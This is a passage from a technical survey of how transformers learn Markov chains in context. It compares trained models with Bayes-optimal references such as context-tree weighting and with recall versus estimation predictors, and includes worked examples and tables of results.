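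In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) train a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal task. They prove that its weights stay within a 19-dimensional part of the space of all possible weights, and in their experiments three of these dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head. The training time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. If the same holds for Markov chains, doubling the sequence length would quadruple this time, and an amount of training that is ample for 100-token sequences could leave a model trained on 400-token sequences still on the unigram plateau.

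## Sequences whose memory length or structure is unknown

In the Markov experiments so far, nearly every model was trained on chains of a single order, so it only had to count what followed contexts of one fixed length. If the order varies from sequence to sequence, no single n-gram estimator is the right reference. An estimator that always uses one token of context misses any longer dependence, however long the sequence gets. But if the next token depends only on the previous one, using five tokens of context wastes most of the data. In a sequence of 1,536 tokens over an alphabet of three, each of the 243 five-token contexts occurs about six times on average, while each single token occurs about 512 times.

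The Bayes-optimal predictor averages over the possible structures m, such as orders or lags:

P(next | prompt) = Σₘ P(m | prompt) · P(next | prompt, m)

### Averaging over context trees

In a variable-order Markov chain, the number of past tokens that affect the next one depends on what those tokens are. In a sequence of 0s and 1s, for example, the next token might depend only on the last token if it is 1, but on the last two if it is 0. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) represents such a chain as a tree. The root is the empty context, each branch adds one older token, and every node has either one child per token or none. Each leaf is a context with its own next-token probabilities. In the example, the leaves are 1, 00 and 10, written with the oldest token first.

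With three possible tokens and a memory of up to five, there are about 6 × 10²⁵ such trees. Context-tree weighting (CTW), an algorithm from data compression, averages over all of them exactly using statistics for at most 364 contexts. This works because the subtrees below a split are independent, as in the recursion for decision trees.

The prior grows a tree from the root. Each node stops with probability λ and otherwise branches, up to a maximum depth D. The probabilities at each leaf come from a Dirichlet distribution, usually with α = ½. For two symbols, CTW starts by computing the evidence E for every context: the probability of the symbols that followed it, if that context were a leaf. This is the product of the smoothed forecasts

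(earlier occurrences of this symbol + ½) / (all earlier symbols + 1)

Two 0s in a row, for instance, have evidence ½ · ¾ = 0.375. The algorithm then works from the longest contexts back to the root and computes

W = λE + (1 − λ) · (product of the children's W)

At maximum depth, W is simply E. At the root, W is the probability of the whole sequence, averaged over all trees.

In this example, the sequence is 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0, with D = 2 and λ = ½, and the first two symbols serve only as context.

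| Context | Followed by 0 | Followed by 1 | E | Product of children's W | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.375 | – | 0.375 |
| 00 | 0 | 2 | 0.375 | – | 0.375 |
| 01 | 2 | 0 | 0.375 | – | 0.375 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.0234 | 0.1406 | 0.0820 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Empty | 4 | 2 | 0.0068 | 0.0308 | 0.0188 |

When the last symbol is 0, also using the symbol before it makes the data six times as probable. When the last symbol is 1, this makes no difference, because the context 11 never occurs.

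To find the probability that the next symbol is 0, the algorithm appends a 0, recomputes W at the root and divides by the old value, which gives 0.76. This equals a weighted average of the forecasts from three smoothed counting rules. The rule that ignores context gives 0 a probability of 0.64 and has weight 0.18. The rule that uses one symbol of context gives 0.50 and has weight 0.12, and the rule that uses two gives 0.83 and has weight 0.70. If the pattern continues for six more symbols, the weight on the two-symbol rule rises to 0.98 and the forecast to 0.89.

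CTW is Bayes-optimal only for the prior it uses. With λ = 0.15 instead of ½, the forecast after the original eight symbols would be 0.82. An experimenter who trained a transformer with one value of λ and ran CTW with the other could mistake this difference for an error in the transformer.

### How closely transformers follow context-tree weighting

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2024) and *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on sequences generated by random context trees and compared them with context tree weighting (CTW), using a prior that matched the distribution of the trees.

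| | Zhou and colleagues | Grau-Moya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 3 tokens | 2 tokens |
| Maximum memory | 5 | 24 |
| Probability of stopping at a node | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Training length | 1,536 | 256 |
| Layers | 1 and upwards | 2, 4 or 6 |
| Numbers per position | 128 | 16, 64 or 256 |

In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a one-layer transformer did only slightly better than unigram counting. Models with two or more layers followed CTW's loss fairly closely over the whole sequence. Extra layers helped a little, up to about four. CTW is Bayes-optimal here, so a small gap in loss means similar forecasts. The main text shows the gap as curves but doesn't give a number for its size.

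Tuned Kneser–Ney smoothing, a language-modelling method, did clearly worse than CTW. Kneser–Ney mostly uses counts at one fixed maximum order and blends in shorter contexts when data are scarce. Its loss levelled off above the optimum when the maximum order was too low, and it learned short-memory contexts too slowly when the order was high enough. The transformers with two or more layers were therefore closest to the average over trees.

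Grau-Moya and colleagues trained three sizes of transformer on 64 million sequences each, with three random seeds per size, and tested them on 6,000 new sequences. They measured regret, the extra log loss compared with forecasting from the true probabilities. Larger models had lower regret, and the largest matched CTW. Its forecasts also overlapped with CTW's on an example sequence. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, however, the transformers' forecasts deteriorated rapidly after position 256, the training length.

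An average over this test set gives a lot of weight to easy cases. With a stopping probability of ½, half of all trees consist of the root alone, so their sequences are tosses of a biased coin, and about 70% of trees have a depth of at most 2. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore broke the results down by tree depth and by the length of the current context. The smaller models predicted well only for shallow trees or short contexts. Contexts of 11 or more symbols were too rare for reliable measurements, so the match is weak evidence about memories near the maximum of 24. Zhou and colleagues used a more demanding prior, under which a sequence of past tokens leads to a leaf at the full depth of five with probability 0.44.

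### Why frequencies alone are not enough

An attention head that gives partial matches some weight also mixes forecasts of several orders. But its weights depend on how many positions match, whereas CTW's also depend on how much the longer context improves the predictions. In the example, CTW gives the two-symbol context six times the weight of the one-symbol context. Half of the evidence for this weighting comes from the context 00, although the current context is 10. A network that looked only at what followed the current context and its shorter versions would miss that half.

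Computing the weights also requires counts, but a softmax produces only proportions. If a context is always followed by 0, an averaging head outputs the same value whether the context has occurred once or a hundred times. Zhou and colleagues show how a transformer could recover the counts by also collecting backward statistics, which are the proportions of tokens that came before each context. In the example, 4 of the 6 counted positions follow a 0. In 2 of those 4, the symbol before that 0 was 1, and the next symbol was 0 both times. The count is therefore 6 · 4/6 · 2/4 · 1 = 2.

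Their full construction has D + 2 layers. The first layer copies recent tokens to each position, the second collects the statistics for every context length, and the remaining D layers carry out the recursion from the longest context to the root. The construction uses seven layers for their task, although two nearly suffice in practice.

To find out what a two-layer model might be doing instead, Zhou and colleagues set the attention layers by hand to supply the statistics and trained only the last feed-forward network and the output layer. All versions performed similarly, though those with less information about counts did worse. Supplying the backward statistics worked almost exactly as well as supplying the counts directly. An ordinary two-layer transformer performed most like the versions with full count information, which supports the idea that it computes n-gram forecasts of several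 lengths and blends them with learned, approximate weights. However, this evidence comes from losses and does not show that the ordinary model extracts counts in this way.

Two other results fit this account. Attention-only models did considerably worse than CTW, although two attention layers are enough for fixed-order chains. In the trained transformers, some heads attended to positions a fixed distance back, as if copying recent tokens. Others attended to earlier places with the same context, and different heads matched contexts of different lengths.

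### Choosing the simpler of two orders

An order-3 chain can reproduce any order-1 chain by ignoring the two older tokens, so a transformer trained on both could use order-3 counts for both. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does. A six-layer transformer was trained on 300-token sequences over a three-symbol alphabet, half from random order-1 chains and half from random order-3 chains. The paper then measured the KL divergence between the transformer's forecasts and raw counts of different orders.

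On new order-1 sequences, the model's predictions were closest to bigram counts, and on order-3 sequences they were closest to tetragram counts, which use three tokens of context. The predictions of a two-layer model trained on orders 1 and 2 were likewise closest to bigram counts on order-1 sequences and to trigram counts on order-2 sequences.

The order-3 sequences are an essential control because a model that never learned to use long contexts would also match bigram counts on order-1 data. A six-layer model with only 30 numbers per position did fail this way, learning bigram counting but not tetragram counting. The tetragram rule also became harder to learn as the share of order-1 sequences in training rose, although larger batches helped.

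Bayes' rule explains the preference for the lower order without any explicit penalty for complexity. The posterior probability of an order is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood, the probability of the prompt averaged over all chains of that order. Higher-order chains are more flexible, so they spread this probability over more possible sequences and each sequence gets less.

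A small example with the CTW formulas shows this. Suppose 00 and 10 have each been followed by one 0 and one 1, so the older symbol makes no difference. Treating them as the single context 0, followed by two 0s and two 1s, gives evidence of 3/128. Treating them as separate contexts gives ⅛ · ⅛ = 2/128, so the data favour the shorter context by 1.5 to 1. With 20 observations divided equally in the same way, the ratio is 2.9 to 1.

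For long prompts, Deora and colleagues use the standard approximation

log P(X | order s) ≈ (best log-likelihood at order s) − ½ Vˢ(V − 1) log T

where V is the number of tokens in the alphabet and T the length of the prompt. If the chain really has order 1, the likelihoods are nearly equal for large T and the penalty decides. If it has order 3, the improvement in fit grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds the penalty, which grows only with log T.

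However, this approximation is too crude at the sequence length used in the experiment. With V = 3 and T = 300, the penalty for order 3 exceeds that for order 1 by 137 nats. Random order-3 chains are only about 0.23 nats per token more predictable with three tokens of context than with one. Even with about 24 nats added for fitting chance patterns, the order-3 log-likelihood would be only about 90 nats higher, so the formula would typically choose order 1 for order-3 sequences, which the trained model did not do.

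The exact evidence gives a more sensible answer and is easy to compute. With uniform priors and three tokens, a context with counts c₁, c₂ and c₃ and total N contributes

2 · c₁! c₂! c₃! / (N + 2)!

and the marginal likelihood is the product over contexts. If all contexts of the same length occurred equally often, order-1 data would favour order 1 by about 29 nats at 300 tokens. Unequal frequencies lower this figure, but it should still be decisive. The cost of the extra flexibility is also small enough for order 3 to win on typical order-3 data.

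These formulas would give an experimenter the exact Bayes-optimal forecast, which smooths the counts and weights both orders. Deora and colleagues compared the model only with raw counts of single orders. At 300 tokens, a three-token context has occurred about 11 times, so the optimal order-3 forecast still gives about one-fifth of its weight to the uniform distribution, and a perfect model would not match raw tetragram counts exactly. On prompts of around 30 tokens, data from an order-1 chain favour order 1 by only about 3 nats by the same rough calculation, so a transformer that averages over orders would differ measurably from one that picks the most probable order.

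The preference depends on the training distribution. A transformer trained only on order-3 chains did not switch to bigram counts when given order-1 sequences. A Bayesian predictor with that training distribution as its prior would not switch either, since the prior gives order-1 chains no special weight. When the model trained on orders 1 and 3 was given order-2 sequences, which were not in its training data, its forecasts were almost equally close to trigram and tetragram counts. On order-4 sequences it used tetragram counts.

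Deora and colleagues found a similar preference in noiseless linear regression, where half the training tasks used all d inputs and half, the simple tasks, used only the first d/2. Given at least d/2 but fewer than d examples of a simple task, least squares can fit them perfectly using either all the inputs or only the first d/2. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the restricted fit. They derive a large posterior ratio in favour of the simple family for large d, but the posterior probability of that family is exactly 1 at any d once more than d/2 examples fit the restricted model, because a task that uses all the inputs would produce such examples with probability zero.

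They also gave GPT-4 prompts of labelled bit strings in which each label matched both the first bit and the majority of three other bits. On queries where the two rules disagreed, GPT-4 mostly followed the first bit. The prior is unknown here, so this preference cannot be compared with a Bayes-optimal forecast.

### Choosing the lag

In *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025), each token depends on exactly one earlier token, k places back. The lag k changes from sequence to sequence, but the table of transition probabilities stays the same throughout training, so the transformer can store the table in its weights and has to infer only the lag from the prompt.

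A sequence with lag 5 is an order-5 chain, so n-gram counting could in principle predict it. But with the experiments' five-token alphabet, it would have to learn 3,125 contexts from 128 tokens. The useful reference estimators instead use the known transition table. Bayesian model averaging weights each lag's forecast by its posterior probability, and maximum likelihood uses only the lag that makes the sequence most probable.

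Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, the table repeats the earlier token with probability 0.9, and the lag is 1 or 2. After A B A, the third token has probability 0.1 under lag 1 and 0.9 under lag 2, so the posterior probability of lag 2 is 0.9. B comes next with probability 0.9 under lag 2 and 0.1 under lag 1. Weighting these by the posterior gives 0.82, while maximum likelihood gives 0.90. After A B A B, the posterior average for A is 0.89 and the maximum-likelihood forecast is 0.90, so the two references differ noticeably only on short prompts.

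D'Angelo and colleagues construct a three-layer transformer that does something slightly different from both. At each position, the first layer calculates how well the token at each possible lag predicts the current one, and scales these probabilities to sum to one. In the example, the third token gives lag 1 a score of 0.1 and lag 2 a score of 0.9. The second layer averages the scores over the sequence, and the third attends to the token at each lag with weight proportional to

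exp(β · average score)

The output layer then looks up the transition probabilities for that token. With a large β, the construction selects one lag almost completely.

The exponent contains an average, whereas the log of the posterior probability contains a sum, which grows as evidence accumulates. With β = 100, as in the experiments, the construction already puts almost all its weight on lag 2 after A B A. It also uses probabilities in its scores instead of their logarithms. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that, with two candidate lags and in some other special cases, the correct lag has at least as high an expected score as any other. They rely on simulations for the general case.

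Three-layer transformers were trained on several sets of lags, and error was measured as the KL divergence from the true next-token probabilities. With enough heads, both the construction and the trained models matched the error of maximum likelihood. With only two possible lags, the trained models' error on short sequences seemed closer to that of Bayesian averaging. Because these results compare only errors, they do not establish which reference method the models' individual predictions resemble most.

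The attention patterns add some support for the construction. In the trained models, the first and third layers looked almost the same as in the construction, and the third attended to the correct lag. The second layer's pattern was related but different. Trained models with a single head in the second layer also did better than the single-head construction, by a method that D'Angelo and colleagues could not interpret. Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads tested, and using more than three layers gave no improvement.

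### Hidden states and n-gram approximations

Even a variable-order chain may be the wrong model for sequences from random finite automata. For example, a machine might emit 0 or 1 with equal probability, but always follow a 1 with a second 1 before the next random choice, so that 1s come in runs of even length. After 0 1 1 the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, while after 0 1 1 1 it must be 1. Both sequences end in 1 1, so trigram counting gives them the same estimate for the probability of 1, which converges to ⅔. Longer contexts make such mistakes rarer, but no fixed length eliminates them, because a run of 1s can fill the whole context and leave it unclear whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

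In the regular-language experiments by Akyürek, Wang and colleagues described earlier, the transformer's predictions were closer to a trigram model's than to the true probabilities (total variation distances of 0.21 and 0.36). By the triangle inequality, the trigram model's predictions must be at least 0.15 from the true probabilities, so the transformer shares some of the trigram model's errors. This is good evidence that the transformer had not recovered the automaton, but it doesn't show that its forecasts were poor for the amount of data available. Even the optimal forecast differs from the true probabilities on a finite prompt, and the comparison did not include a Bayesian average over automata.

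The closest match was the small network that blends n-gram frequencies. Zhou and colleagues point out that it resembles their own account of two-layer transformers. They say that Akyürek and colleagues suggested such blending might be optimal, but that on context trees it only approximates the optimal weights. Blending is also limited on automata, because no blend of short n-grams can track whether the length of a long run of 1s is even or odd. Prompts that end in such runs would therefore be a good test. A model that only blends short n-grams would give nearly the same forecast after 20 ones as after 21, while the forecasts of a model that tracks the hidden state would alternate between ½ and 1.

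## When the model recalls training tasks instead of estimating

In the experiments with unknown lags, a transformer could store the transition table in its weights because the table never changed. A transformer trained on a finite pool of Markov chains can store a table for every chain. It can then predict the next token by working out which chain probably produced the prompt and using that chain's stored probabilities. This method is called recall. The alternative is estimation, which infers the transition probabilities from the prompt alone, as counting estimators do.

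### One formula with two priors

Let T(i, j) be the probability that token j follows token i. If the current token is i, the Bayesian forecast is

P(next token is j) = ∫ P(T | prompt) · T(i, j) dT

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* derives both methods from this formula. With a prior that makes all rows of T equally likely, the formula gives Laplace-smoothed bigram counting. If the prior allows only the matrices in the training pool, the integral becomes an average of those matrices, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

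Recall minimises the training loss because it is Bayes-optimal for the pool of training tasks. Estimation is optimal for the wider distribution from which the experimenter drew the pool. Some researchers have called estimation "non-Bayesian" because it does not minimise the training loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) replies that the useful question is under what assumptions a prediction is Bayesian.

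Suppose the pool holds two chains over the tokens A and B. One repeats the current token with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. On a prompt from either chain, recall soon settles on the right probability, while counting approaches it more slowly.

Now suppose the prompt comes from a new chain that repeats with probability 0.6. Before any transitions, recall averages the stored chains and gives a repeat a probability of 0.55, which is nearly right. A longer prompt makes recall less accurate on this chain, because the first stored chain becomes more probable and the forecast moves to 0.9. Counting converges to 0.6 as the prompt grows.

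### Four predictors

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, compared a transformer with four predictors, which combine recall or estimation with unigram or bigram statistics. For a prompt x₁, …, x_t that ends in token i, their forecasts for token j are:

- **Unigram recall:** proportional to Σₙ pₙ · πₙ(x₁) · πₙ(x₂) · … · πₙ(x_t) · Tₙ(i, j)
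- **Bigram recall:** proportional to Σₙ pₙ · Tₙ(x₁, x₂) · Tₙ(x₂, x₃) · … · Tₙ(x_{t−1}, x_t) · Tₙ(i, j)
- **Unigram estimation:** (occurrences of j in the prompt) / t
- **Bigram estimation:** (cⱼ + 1) / (N + V)

Here pₙ is the share of training sequences that come from chain n, and πₙ gives that chain's long-run token frequencies. As before, V is the alphabet size, and of the N tokens that followed earlier occurrences of i, cⱼ were j. Unigram recall uses only token frequencies to identify the chain, then forecasts with that chain's full transition matrix. If each sequence's first token is drawn from the long-run frequencies, exact bigram recall also needs the factor πₙ(x₁), which *Distinct mechanisms* includes.

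With the two stored chains above, equally common in training, the prompt A A A B B B A gives four different forecasts.

| Predictor | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|
| Unigram recall | 0.55 |
| Bigram recall | 0.81 |
| Unigram estimation | 0.57 |
| Bigram estimation | 0.60 |

Bigram recall gives the most confident prediction because all six transitions help identify the chain, whereas bigram estimation can use only the three that start from A. Unigram recall cannot distinguish the stored chains because both tokens are equally common in each.

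### Where each predictor fits

Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 512-token sequences with an alphabet of ten. Every training sequence was new, but its chain always came from a pool of chains with uniformly random transition rows. Pool sizes ranged from 4 to 2,048 chains, doubling each time. The 400-token test prompts came from either pool chains or new ones.

To test whether the model used bigram statistics, the researchers shuffled the tokens in each prompt, which keeps the token frequencies but destroys the information in adjacent pairs. They divided the resulting increase in error by the error of always predicting the chain's long-run frequencies, then limited the score to values between 0 and 1. A model that uses only unigram statistics should score about 0.

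The test for recall compares the training pool with an equally large set of fresh random matrices. The researchers gave the model prompts from a chain in neither set and collected its forecasts after each of the ten tokens into a matrix. They then found the smallest KL divergence from any pool matrix to this matrix, and likewise for the fresh set. The score is

1 − (smallest divergence for the pool) / (smallest divergence for the fresh set)

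again limited to values between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the model reproduces a stored matrix exactly and close to 0 if it has no preference for the pool. The test needs a new chain because good estimation on a pool chain would also produce a matrix close to a stored one.

The two scores divided combinations of pool size and training time into four regions. The model tended to recall training tasks when the pool was small and to estimate when it was large, and it began using bigrams with more training. The KL divergences between the model and each predictor gave the same regions.

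*Distinct mechanisms* reproduces this pattern with sequences of 256 tokens. Its maps show the divergence from each predictor to the model, averaged over prompt positions with equal weight on pool chains and new chains. Early in training, the model's forecasts are closest to unigram estimation for nearly every pool size. With small pools, they then move towards unigram recall and gradually towards bigram recall, while with larger pools they jump to bigram estimation. The maps are ambiguous for large pools early in training, when the model is close to both unigram predictors because both forecast nearly uniform probabilities.

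### Different circuits behind the regions

The paper then traced the circuit in each region by replacing the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the forecasts changed.

| Region | First attention layer | Later computation |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram estimation | Averages over all tokens | A feed-forward network turns frequencies into a forecast |
| Unigram recall | Averages over all tokens | Feed-forward networks combine the average with the current token and look up a stored matrix |
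| Bigram estimation | Attends to the previous token | An induction head supplies the bigram frequencies |
| Bigram recall | Attends to the previous token | The second attention layer averages encoded pairs, and a feed-forward network decodes the result |

In bigram recall, the averaged vector represents which stored chain the prompt probably came from. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from another chain's prompt, the model used the other chain's transition probabilities for the current token. This is strong evidence of recall because changing the vector changed which stored matrix the model used.

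The same kind of circuit can support either bigram recall or bigram estimation, so knowing which predictor matches the model in a region does not determine the mechanism. In a reduced network with no induction head, the circuit for bigram recall learned bigram estimation when the pool of training tasks was very large and the averaged vector had roughly 100 or more numbers, enough to hold every transition probability.

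### A mixture of the four predictors

To describe models between the regions, Park and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the four predictors to each model's forecasts. They chose the weights to minimise

E ‖ p_model − Σₐ wₐpₐ ‖², with every wₐ ≥ 0 and Σₐ wₐ = 1

They fitted one set of weights per pool size and training checkpoint, using prompts from 300 pool chains. The remaining error was typically around 0.001 but rose to about 0.005 at the boundaries between regions.

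These numbers are small compared with 0.082, the average squared distance between a uniform forecast and a random row of ten transition probabilities. A stricter comparison is with the distance between the leading candidates, bigram recall and bigram estimation, which is only about 0.016 when the current token has occurred 40 times and recall has identified the chain. If the fitting error is a sum over the ten tokens, as the formula suggests, an error of 0.005 is almost a third of that distance.

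Park and colleagues make a good case that the weights are informative. Weights fitted only to pool prompts predicted the rise and fall of the model's error on new chains fairly well. When they used four arbitrary predictors instead, such as one that always forecasts the same token, the weights showed no regions. When they combined all eight predictors, the arbitrary ones received almost no weight. They also recovered stored transition matrices from feed-forward neurons after a model had switched to bigram recall, but not while it was using bigram estimation.

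However, a good fit does not establish that the model runs four separate procedures and averages their outputs. Consider a single Bayesian predictor whose prior gives half its probability to the pool and half to new chains. Its forecast is

w · (bigram recall) + (1 − w) · (bigram estimation)

where w is the posterior probability that the prompt came from the pool. This is one inference with one prior, and w changes from prompt to prompt. Park and colleagues' own results hint at such a dependence. Their fixed weights always predicted a slightly higher error on new chains than the model had, and they suggest that recall may operate more strongly on prompts from the pool.

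A model could also recall some chains and estimate the rest. *Distinct mechanisms* reports such partial recall in pools of more than about 256 chains. If a model recalled half of the pool, the best fixed weights on the two forecasts would be one half each, even though the model never blended them. The fit would leave an error of about ¼ · 0.016 = 0.004, close to what Park and colleagues found at the boundaries. Fitting the weights separately for each chain would distinguish partial recall from blending.

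Two other papers also question whether recall and estimation are separate, competing strategies. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a task that a model can solve either from its weights or from its prompt. The model ended up using a hybrid of the two strategies. Their circuits overlapped, and learning either one could help the model learn the other. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), the solution that generalises is approximately a simplified version of the one that memorises. A model that still underfits the training pool would then appear to be estimating, even though it has no separate estimation procedure for recall to replace.

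The mixture is best treated as a compact description of the model's forecasts. The tracing and replacement experiments are much better evidence of distinct mechanisms, but they do not show that a model between two regions runs both mechanisms in full.

### How estimation appears and is later lost

With a pool of 128 chains, Park and colleagues saw bigram estimation appear at about 600 training steps, when the error fell sharply on both pool chains and new ones. With further training, the error kept falling on pool chains but rose again on new chains, as bigram recall slowly replaced estimation.

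The training loss explains the direction of this change. When the current token has occurred 40 times in a prompt from the pool, bigram estimation has an expected log loss about 0.08 nats higher than that of a predictor that knows the chain. A model that has identified the chain can remove most of this excess by recalling it. The training loss does not penalize poor predictions on chains outside the pool.

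At 839 training steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as the pool grew to 64 chains, then abruptly as it grew further. With larger pools, the error was almost the same on new chains as on pool chains. The pool size at which the abrupt drop begins depends on when training stops. With 2,048 chains, the model did not noticeably return to recall within the training budget.

In *Distinct mechanisms*, a model trained on fewer than about 94 chains never learns bigram estimation. With between about 94 and 7,000 chains, it learns bigram estimation but eventually loses it. The paper proposes that above about 7,000 chains, the model keeps bigram estimation once it has learned it.

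Near the lower threshold, chance affects whether a model learns to estimate. Of 64 models trained on 94 chains from different random seeds, some soon learned bigram estimation and others still had not after 50,000 steps. The researchers explain this as a race between learning to recall and learning to estimate. Slowing the development of previous-token attention roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the model the chain's identity during training, which speeds up recall, raised it about tenfold.

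The upper threshold is less certain because it comes from extrapolation. The time before recall takes over appears to diverge near 7,000 chains, but a straight-line extrapolation of the share of memorised chains reaches zero near 5,000. Limited capacity is a plausible cause of the threshold, since the transformer has about 91,000 weights and the transition matrices of 7,000 chains contain 630,000 free probabilities. In the paper's reduced network, removing one layer from the part that decodes the stored chain lowered the threshold about tenfold.

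The number of training chains needed for estimation also depends on the model's architecture and the alphabet size. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the baseline model needed 64 chains before bigram estimation appeared. Making the model four times as wide raised this to 1,024, learned position encodings raised it to 256, and much smaller feed-forward networks lowered it to 32. With an alphabet of two, even 2,048 chains were too few for estimation to predominate, presumably because each chain then has only 2 free probabilities to store instead of 90.

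The effect of model size depends on whether the experimenter matches training steps or computation. Larger models seemed better at learning to estimate when all models trained for the same number of steps. Park and colleagues found the opposite when they matched estimated computation, which gives smaller models more steps.

In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) varied the model's width from 8 to 512 and the training pool from 1 to 10,000 chains, with an alphabet of 30. Small pools led to memorisation, especially in wide models. With large pools, models up to width 32 learned neither to recall nor to estimate, while wider models switched suddenly to estimation and developed an induction head. A model therefore needs enough width to learn estimation, but more width also makes a small pool easier to memorise.

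Lepage and colleagues also trained a model on a single chain, but randomly relabelled its 30 tokens for every sequence. This model did about as well on new chains as one trained with a fresh chain for every sequence. Relabelling produces up to 30!, or about 3 × 10³², different transition matrices, far too many to store separately. Training tasks can therefore vary far more than the number of underlying chains suggests.

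### Why the boundaries fall there

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the boundaries as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Recall has a lower loss on the training pool but is more complex, because it must store the tasks. They write the log odds of recall over estimation as

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK^β

In this formula, N is the amount of training, ΔL is recall's advantage in average loss, and ΔK^β is the difference in complexity penalty. They estimate each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data, then raise that estimate to the power β. The model's forecast is a weighted average that gives recall a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

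Early in training, the penalty dominates and favours estimation. The loss term grows with training, so recall takes over when η reaches zero, at

N* = [ ΔK^β / (γ · ΔL) ]^(1/(1−α))

A larger pool of training tasks makes recall more complex and may also reduce how much it lowers the loss compared with estimation. The training time before the model stops estimating can therefore grow faster than the pool.

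The researchers fitted the three constants α, β and γ to models from 11 training runs at a time. They tested the formula on linear regression, classification and a simpler sequence task in which every token comes independently from an urn, but not on Markov chains. The formula fit closely across many settings, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression and an average rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. The measured loss times in the urn task also grew faster than the pool, although the last two departed from the prediction.

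Such a close fit with three constants is good evidence for the form of the trade-off but weaker evidence about its cause, because compressed file size may be a poor measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to learn. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also fitted forecasts only on sequences from the training pool. Extending the formula to Markov chains would require at least a choice between unigram and bigram statistics.

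A shortage of training data could produce a similar order of events. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses documents generated from a finite set of topics. Learning the specialised solution takes more data as the number of topics grows, but learning the in-context solution does not. With enough topics, the model therefore learns the in-context solution first, and adding more topics makes that solution last longer. In this theory, the specialised solution's excess loss is about half the number of topic parameters divided by the number of training tokens.

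If the same rate applied to Park and colleagues' pool of 64 chains, the excess would be below 0.001 nats after 100 steps, but recall began to replace estimation only after about 1,000 steps. The delay is therefore more likely due to the difficulty of training the recall circuit than to a lack of data.

### What to report with a match

A report that a transformer matches bigram counting should state the pool size, training time and prompt length. The same network can match bigram estimation at one checkpoint and bigram recall at a later one. Near a threshold, the report should also include results from several training seeds. If the pool is finite, the reference estimators should include recall, which is easy to compute because it needs only one likelihood per stored chain.

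Recall needs less data than estimation, so prompt length matters. *Distinct mechanisms* finds that, with 128 chains, exact bigram recall approaches its best loss after about 100 tokens, while bigram estimation reaches a comparable loss only at about 10,000. The two are therefore hard to tell apart on very long prompts from the pool.

Prompts from chains outside the training pool distinguish recall from estimation better, because estimation improves with prompt length and recall usually does not. Short prompts from chains in the pool are also useful when the last token has not appeared earlier in the prompt. A bigram estimator must then give every possible next token the same probability, but a model that recalls training chains may already have identified the chain from the other transitions and can predict from its stored transition probabilities for the last token.

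## Testing a match on data unlike the training data

Prompts from new chains can reveal that a model relies on memorized chains from its training pool instead of counting. Experimenters can change the test data in many other ways to check whether a model still matches a reference estimator on prompts unlike those used in training.

The training loss measures prediction error only on prompts drawn from the training distribution. Suppose every training input has two coordinates and the second is always 0. Least squares on both coordinates and least squares on the first alone then make the same predictions on every training prompt, so they have the same training loss. But if the examples are (1, 0) with output 3 and (0, 1) with output 2, and the query is (1, 1), the first method predicts 5 and the second predicts 3.

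To predict how the transformer will behave on new data, the experimenter uses the reference estimator with the same prior, penalty or smoothing constant as for the training family, because retuning it on the new data would test a different claim. Before running the transformer, the experimenter calculates the reference's error on the new data and checks that rival procedures would have a different error. The reference is usually no longer optimal on the new data, so the experimenter should compare predictions as well as errors.

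### Tokens that encode two chains

Feder and Urbanke tested transformers in this way on sources where evidence about one context also informs predictions in another. In one source, each of 16 tokens stands for a pair of symbols, the first from an alphabet of two and the second from an alphabet of eight. Two independent Markov chains generate the two symbols, and a hidden code assigns a token to each pair. The code and the chains change from sequence to sequence.

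If the tokens G and M stand for pairs with the same second symbol, the next second symbol has the same probabilities after G as after M, so every transition out of G is also evidence about M. Bigram counting doesn't use this evidence because it treats each context separately. It estimates 240 free probabilities, while the two chains together have only 58.

The Bayes-optimal predictor averages over all 259,459,200 codes that differ in substance. Over 1,024 predictions, its total loss is 27.5 bits higher than that of a predictor given the code, which is almost the 27.95 bits needed to specify one of those codes.

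The table gives the regret (the extra log loss from not knowing the true probabilities) after 1,024 tokens. Where there are two values, they come from two training runs.

| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace-smoothed bigram counting | – | 0.124 |
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143, 0.134 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128, 0.120 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107, 0.056 |
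| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040, 0.040 |
| Bayes-optimal | – | 0.038 |

The two-layer models did about as well as a predictor that ignores the hidden structure, and four times as much training hardly changed this. The eight-layer models came close to the optimum. The two four-layer runs differed by almost a factor of two, so a single run could have been misleading.

The eight-layer models were further from the optimum on shorter prompts, with a gap of 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 tokens. Feder and Urbanke suggest that this stage is the hardest to imitate because the prompt narrows down the possible codes but doesn't yet identify one.

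### Two changes to the source

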